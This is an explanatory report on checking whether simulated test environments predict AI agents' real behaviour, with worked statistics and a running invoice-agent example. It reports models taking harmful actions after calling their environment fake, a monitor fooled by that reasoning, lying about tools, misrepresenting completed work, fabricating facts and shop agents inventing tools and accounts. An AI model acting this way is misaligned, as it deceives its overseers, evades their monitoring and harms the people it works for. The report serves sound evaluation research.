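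In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that everyone it met was a bot or an actor. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to act harmfully when they did.

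According to the models' stated beliefs, $r_{\text{does not}}$ was zero, so the observed rate was $a$ times $r_{\text{suspects}}$. Suppose a model suspected a simulation in 60% of test runs and did harm in half of those. The test would show a rate of 30%. If the same model suspected a simulation in 10% of comparable real situations, its real rate would be 5%. The replication doesn't measure how often models suspect a simulation in real situations, so it can't predict the real rate.

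Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these figures. The model that simulated the internet also tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The tested models were also right that they were in a simulation, and they may have recognised it from messages that read as if a language model had written them. Correctly recognising a simulation is less worrying than mistaking the real internet for one, but the replication can measure only correct recognition.

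Harmful actions still matter when the model has correctly recognised a simulation. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A model with that habit could behave just as badly at a real firm that seemed odd to it.

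The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 points in opposite directions, perhaps because the two models faced different kinds of test. Sonnet 4.5's honeypots looked like tests of its ethics, which a model passes by refusing, whereas Mythos 5 was in a hacking exercise, where the goal is to break in. If that is the reason, the effect of suspicion depends on what the agent thinks the testers want. An invoice agent that suspects a test of honesty would probably report the double payment, but it might relabel the payment if it suspects a bookkeeping exercise graded on whether the accounts balance.

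### Belief or excuse?

When an agent writes that the firm is simulated and then relabels the payment, testers have to decide whether to discard the run as a recognition effect. Discarding it makes sense if the belief is sincere and the agent would have been honest at a firm it thought was real. But the agent may have claimed the firm was simulated to justify something it was going to do anyway. It could then give the same excuse at a real firm, and the testers would be discarding the behaviour they were looking for.

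In the replication, a belief that something was fake accompanied every severely harmful action. The belief may have caused the harm, but the same pattern would appear if the model came up with the belief to justify continuing.

Anthropic found several signs that Mythos 5's claims were partly justification. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real after reaching it, whereas the internal research model used about 50,000 tokens on such tests and related reasoning. In five cases, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though never when it was considering a harmful action. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic told it the question was private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the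 admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic also used experimental tools meant to translate the model's activations into words. The tools found a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions for which the reasoning referred to a simulation. Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence because the tools can invent explanations.

There is also evidence against deliberate deception. The testers had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, and it abandoned its original route when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, though its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Most plausibly, the model's stated belief shifted to fit what it was already doing. In that case, the model may not have been lying, but its stated belief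 may not explain its behaviour well either.

The most useful check for the invoice test would be to return to the moment just before the agent relabelled the payment, add convincing signs that the firm was real, and run day 23 several times from there. If the agent stopped calling the firm simulated but concealed the payment just as often, its claim would not have caused the concealment, and the original run should count. If it reported the payment instead, the claim probably contributed to the concealment. Either way, the testers should keep the original run and record what the agent claimed.

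An agent's claim that nothing real is at stake can mislead the judge as well as the testers. When Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted that claim in the agent's reasoning. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of them. A language model that scores the invoice runs should therefore judge the ledger entries and messages first, without seeing the agent's explanation.

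## Testing a simulation against real use and correcting for its errors

Testers can check a simulation by comparing how often the agent misbehaves in it with how often it misbehaves in real use. They don't need to determine what the agent believes. OpenAI has made this comparison on the largest scale, although mostly for single chat replies rather than weeks of work.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before a release

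Williams and colleagues, whose work on simulated tools came up earlier, call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. **Sample real conversations.** The researchers choose random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
2. **Generate a new reply.** The unreleased model answers the user's last message.
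3. **Search for new problems.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast the rates.** The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model applies it to every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** After the release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model.

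Using the same grader for the simulation and real use makes the comparison fairer. If the grader misses half the lies in both, both measured rates of lying are too low, but their ratio is still right.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for five kinds of misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies.

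| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Across three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a rough forecast would put them in nearly the right order.

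The simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. This forecast was harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no more accurate on average. Where behaviour had really changed, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Testers care most about these cases but can't identify them in advance.

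The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release, without looking at the real results. The table shows the revised forecasts.

### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

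An error like this can come from the environment, if the simulation generates replies or handles tools differently from the real product. It can also come from the prefixes, if people talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. The model and the prefixes were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap came from the environment. The full error is the product of both:

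$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r_{5.4\to5.2}}{r_{5.4\to5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4\to5.4}}{r_{5.4}}$$

Here $r_{5.4\to5.2}$ is GPT-5.4's rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{5.4\to5.4}$ is its rate when it continues its own, and $r_{5.4}$ is its real rate. The first fraction is the prefix error and the second is the environment error.

With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the real product. They have since corrected this difference.

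The same check would work for the invoice test. If the furniture maker already uses an agent, testers can run that agent in the sandbox on a month of work it has already done for real. Any difference beyond chance would come from the sandbox, because the agent and the work are the same.

### Real conversations are hard to recognise as tests

Williams and colleagues also gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each was a test. The copies classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated deployment. The copies relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py.

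The model's reasoning during its work showed a similar pattern. In 62% to 76% of alignment tests, but only 0.12% of real conversations, it considered that someone might be overseeing or grading it. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

This is good evidence for starting from real conversations, but not much evidence about the sandbox. Nearly all the text in a deployment simulation is real because only the last reply is new, whereas every email and ledger entry in the furniture maker's simulated month would be artificial. The traditional tests also included competition mathematics and coding exercises, which nobody had tried to disguise as real use.

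Making a test more realistic also may not change its result. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the model running their tests real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. When compared with real transcripts for realism, the simulated ones won 32.8% of the time on average, up from 4.6%, but how often the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Testers therefore need to measure realism and misbehaviour separately.

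### Why one reply does not validate 30 days

In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's forecasts. That result comes from chat, where one reply usually has little effect on later ones. Even in OpenAI's experiment with coding agents, the new model redid only the final turn.

Suppose testers took 30 real days of an older agent's invoice work and had a new agent redo each day, always starting from the older agent's records. Nothing the new agent did on day 6 would carry over to day 7, so even if each result accurately predicted its behavior on that day, the testers wouldn't know how it would handle a continuous month. If it paid an invoice twice, they would see the mistake but not how the agent would deal with it later. And if the older agent never paid an invoice twice, the new agent would never start a day with a double payment to resolve.

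Small errors can also multiply. Concealment in the invoice test requires the agent to pay twice, nobody to notice for 17 days, and the agent to relabel the payment. If the simulation made each of these three events too rare by a factor of 1.5, it would understate concealment by a factor of about 3.4 ($1.5^3$). Errors in opposite directions might cancel out instead. Testers can tell which happens only from complete runs, so they need long simulated runs to compare with long real ones.

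### Vending-Bench and the real shop

The closest thing to such a pair comes from Andon Labs, which tests agents by giving them businesses to run. In its benchmark Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending machine, including finding suppliers, negotiating and setting prices. According to Epoch AI, the second version covers a simulated year, averages five runs per model, and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers and delays. A run lasts about 2,000 turns, according to a slide published by AI Engineer (2026).

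The real counterpart is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Employees ordered goods over Slack and paid real money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

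The simulated and real businesses produced different kinds of dishonesty. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes agents in simulated businesses that fixed prices with competitors or invented a cheaper offer from another supplier. In the real shops, the lies were mostly attempts to please somebody. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes an agent based on GPT-5 that claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when an employee asked about it, made up the tool's name and inputs. Another agent made up a pricing team with four named members.

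The simulated examples come from newer models, from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards, and the businesses differ in several other ways. These examples therefore don't establish that simulation makes agents greedy or that real customers make them eager to please.

| Difference | In the real shops | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Staff at AI and technology companies, who usually tried to trick each agent several times a day | More pressure than ordinary customers would apply |
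| Human help | Andon Labs intervened regularly and reviewed outgoing emails | Some mistakes had no chance to grow |
| Configuration | Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions along the way | A change in behaviour has several possible causes |
| Staged parts | In the first phase, the email tool sent no real email and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler | The "real" shop also contained a mock service and people playing a part |
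| Repetition | Each shop had one history | Nobody can calculate a rate for comparable runs |

The second phase shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop largely stopped having weeks with negative profit margins. By then, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model, and the agent had a customer database, a web browser, stricter procedures and another agent as its chief executive. The staff had also begun to tire of haggling.

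The real shops are still valuable because they produced events that a simulation might have left out. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the shopkeeper and its chief executive had talked to each other all night, moving from business to "eternal transcendence". These conversations would not have happened in a simulation that skipped the night. Andon Labs also describes a time when customers were asking for refunds and the staff who handled them by hand did not respond for a while. An agent acting as chief executive began to describe the delay as a nuclear apocalypse and filled its records with meaningless tasks. Simulated staff who always answer at once would not have caused this delay.

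Petersson proposes copying a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's accumulated history, and continuing from there in simulation. This is branching from a snapshot, except that the history is real. For example, a listener to an AI-run radio station asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. To measure how often this would happen, Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

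Petersson reports that the agents showed far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The emphasis on early turns matters for a long run, because the simulated part of the history grows every day. All the trials concern one request at one station, so their rate applies to that situation and not to radio stations in general.

### Switching every shortcut on and off

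To find out which shortcut causes a difference, testers have to vary the shortcuts. The earlier plan for measuring suspicion changed one at a time. A *factorial design* varies them all in combination, so every run provides information about every shortcut.

The best template for this is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of what makes models misbehave. The researchers built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 factors, including whether the model had a goal that conflicted with the humans' goals, whether anyone would review its actions, and how much irrelevant material surrounded the task. They set each factor independently at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

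They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplied the *odds* of misbehaviour, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The multiplier is more informative than a difference in percentage points, because a four-point rise is a much bigger change from 1% than from 50%.

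Stated goals, conflicts between goals, and instructions about acceptable conduct or independence had the largest effects on misbehaviour. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect. With more irrelevant material, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. The amount of filler in a mock ledger could therefore bias a test in opposite directions for two agents, and testers can't assume that a correction for one model will work for another.

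The same method could estimate the effects of the four shortcuts. Let $x_P$, $x_S$, $x_R$ and $x_C$ be 1 when a run uses simulated people, mock services, a restored snapshot or a clock that skips idle time, and 0 when it does not. If $p$ is the probability of misbehaviour, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_P x_P + c_S x_S + c_R x_R + c_C x_C$$

Each $c$ measures the effect of one shortcut, which multiplies the odds by $e^{c}$. For example, if mock services halved the odds, a rate of 10% without them would become about 5%.

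Four shortcuts give 16 combinations, but four of these are impossible because testers cannot fast-forward human staff. Ten runs of each of the other 12 would give testers 120 runs. They could then compare 60 runs with mock services against 60 with real software, and 60 with snapshots against 60 without. For people and for the clock, the fair comparison is 40 against 40. If testers instead divided the 120 runs among five versions that changed one thing at a time, each comparison would be only 24 against 24.

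A factorial design can also show whether shortcuts interact. A mock bank might do little harm when the suppliers are simulated too, but confuse human staff who notice its odd records. To measure this interaction, testers would need to add a term such as $c_{PS}x_Px_S$ to the equation, and they would need more runs to estimate it well.

Even 120 runs would be too few for a rare behaviour. To distinguish a concealment rate of 5% from one of 10%, testers would need about 430 runs on each side. A milder and more common behaviour would make more sense, such as claiming to have checked an invoice that the agent never opened. Sixty runs on each side would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. If each run lasted five workdays, with two hours of human work a day, the 40 runs with human staff would take 400 hours. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend studying more frequent, lower-stakes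 behaviour, although they don't discuss shortcuts of this kind.

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in their first environments, so they had to modify them until some appeared. This kind of selection can distort a later comparison with real use. Suppose the invoice testers kept rewriting the simulated version until the agent concealed a payment, then replaced the simulated people with human staff and found less concealment. The drop might mean only that they had selected a version in which concealment happened to be common. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each modification on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. They acknowledge that their environments are still unusually likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

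### Correcting a simulated rate

If testers can run a few tasks both for real and in simulation, they can use the difference to correct the rate from a much larger number of simulated runs. Let $s$ be 1 if the agent misbehaves in a simulated run and 0 if it does not, and let $y$ be the same for a real run. With $N$ simulated runs and $n$ matched pairs, the corrected rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-s_j)$$

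The first term is the ordinary simulated rate. The second is the average amount by which the real result exceeds the simulated one on the same tasks.

Say the invoice agent claims a check it didn't make in 4% of 1,000 simulated runs. The testers also run 50 tasks both ways. The agent misbehaves in five of the real runs and two of the simulated ones, all on different tasks. The difference is therefore +1 for five tasks, −1 for two and 0 for the other 43, and its mean is 3/50, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

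$$\sqrt{\frac{7-50\times0.06^2}{49\times50}} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 points. The corrected rate is 4% + 6% = 10%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0% to 20%. Since that range includes 4%, the pairs don't even establish that the simulation is wrong. More simulated runs would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the pairs. The testers would need 200 pairs to halve it.

The corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the simulation. The 50 real runs alone give a rate of 10% with a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.3 for the corrected rate. The simulated runs added noise because the agent failed on different tasks in simulation than in real use. If the two simulated failures had been on tasks where the agent also failed in real use, the standard error of the corrected rate would have been about 3.4 points, and the simulation would have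 helped. So it matters whether a simulator reproduces failures on the right tasks, as well as whether its overall rate is right.

The arithmetic also depends on how testers choose the pairs. The matched tasks should be a random sample of the tasks in the large simulation, and both sides should use the same model, harness and grader and, if possible, cover the same period. Williams and colleagues found that a single released model's rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one release to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of this.

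Fifty real months of invoices would take 3,000 hours of human work, at two hours a day. A firm that already uses the agent could supply real months from its records, and testers could rebuild those months in the sandbox. They would still have to check the real records for misbehaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### When nothing happens

In many propensity tests, the agent never misbehaves. If its true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no cases in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a simple upper limit known as the *rule of three*:

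$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent never misbehaves in 50 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 runs without misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 never played the song in its 25 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12% in that situation.

In the earlier branching example, 500 branches gave only as much information as about 16 independent runs. If none of the branches contained any misbehaviour, the upper confidence limit on the misbehaviour rate would be roughly 17%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent runs.

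The rule also applies to the correction. If the real and simulated results agreed on all 50 matched tasks, the formula would give a difference of zero with a standard error of zero, which overstates the simulation's accuracy. The two could still disagree on up to about 6% of tasks in general, so the real rate of a behaviour could be as much as 6 points above the simulated one. The agreement therefore gives little reassurance about a behaviour that the simulation puts at 1%, since the real rate could be about 7%.

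OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the situations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. For example, suppose double payments happen in 1% of real months, and the agent conceals 5% of those payments. Testers would expect one concealment in every 2,000 ordinary simulated months. If they simulated only months with a double payment, they would expect one in every 20, and could multiply the measured rate by 1% to estimate the overall rate. They would still need real records to check the 1% figure.

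### Behaviour that nobody can stage for real

A matched pair needs a real situation as well as a simulated one, and nobody can responsibly create the real one for the most serious behaviours. Testers can let an agent falsely claim that it checked something and then correct the record, but they can't give it a real opportunity to defraud a supplier, sabotage safety research or attack another company's computers. The security incidents described earlier did involve real attacks, but they were accidents, and nobody has counted how often agents in comparable situations did nothing wrong.

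Any correction therefore has to come from milder behaviour, and OpenAI's results give little reason to think that it will carry over to more serious behaviour. To match real use of GPT-5.4, testers would have had to multiply the forecast for lying about tools by 1.04, for fabricating facts by 2.5, for calculator hacking by 21 and for concealing uncertainty by 0.73. The corrections differ this much even though all four behaviours are forms of dishonesty and the forecasts came from the same model and simulation.

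There is also reason to expect the errors to differ for serious misbehaviour. Souly and colleagues found that models took sabotage tasks for tests even in settings they could barely recognise as tests when the work was ordinary. An agent may therefore suspect a test when it has the chance to commit fraud but not when it skips a routine check. Measuring the milder behaviour would then show how the simulation changes the agent's circumstances, but not how the agent reacts to an obvious test of its honesty.

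Testers can at least measure how much the correction varies. In the invoice test, they could calculate it separately for unopened invoices, late reports of small errors and exaggerated progress notes. If the three corrections were similar, applying one to the concealment rate would still be a guess, though a more reasonable one. If they differed as much as OpenAI's, the testers should report the simulated concealment rate uncorrected and state that they have no real measurement to compare it with.
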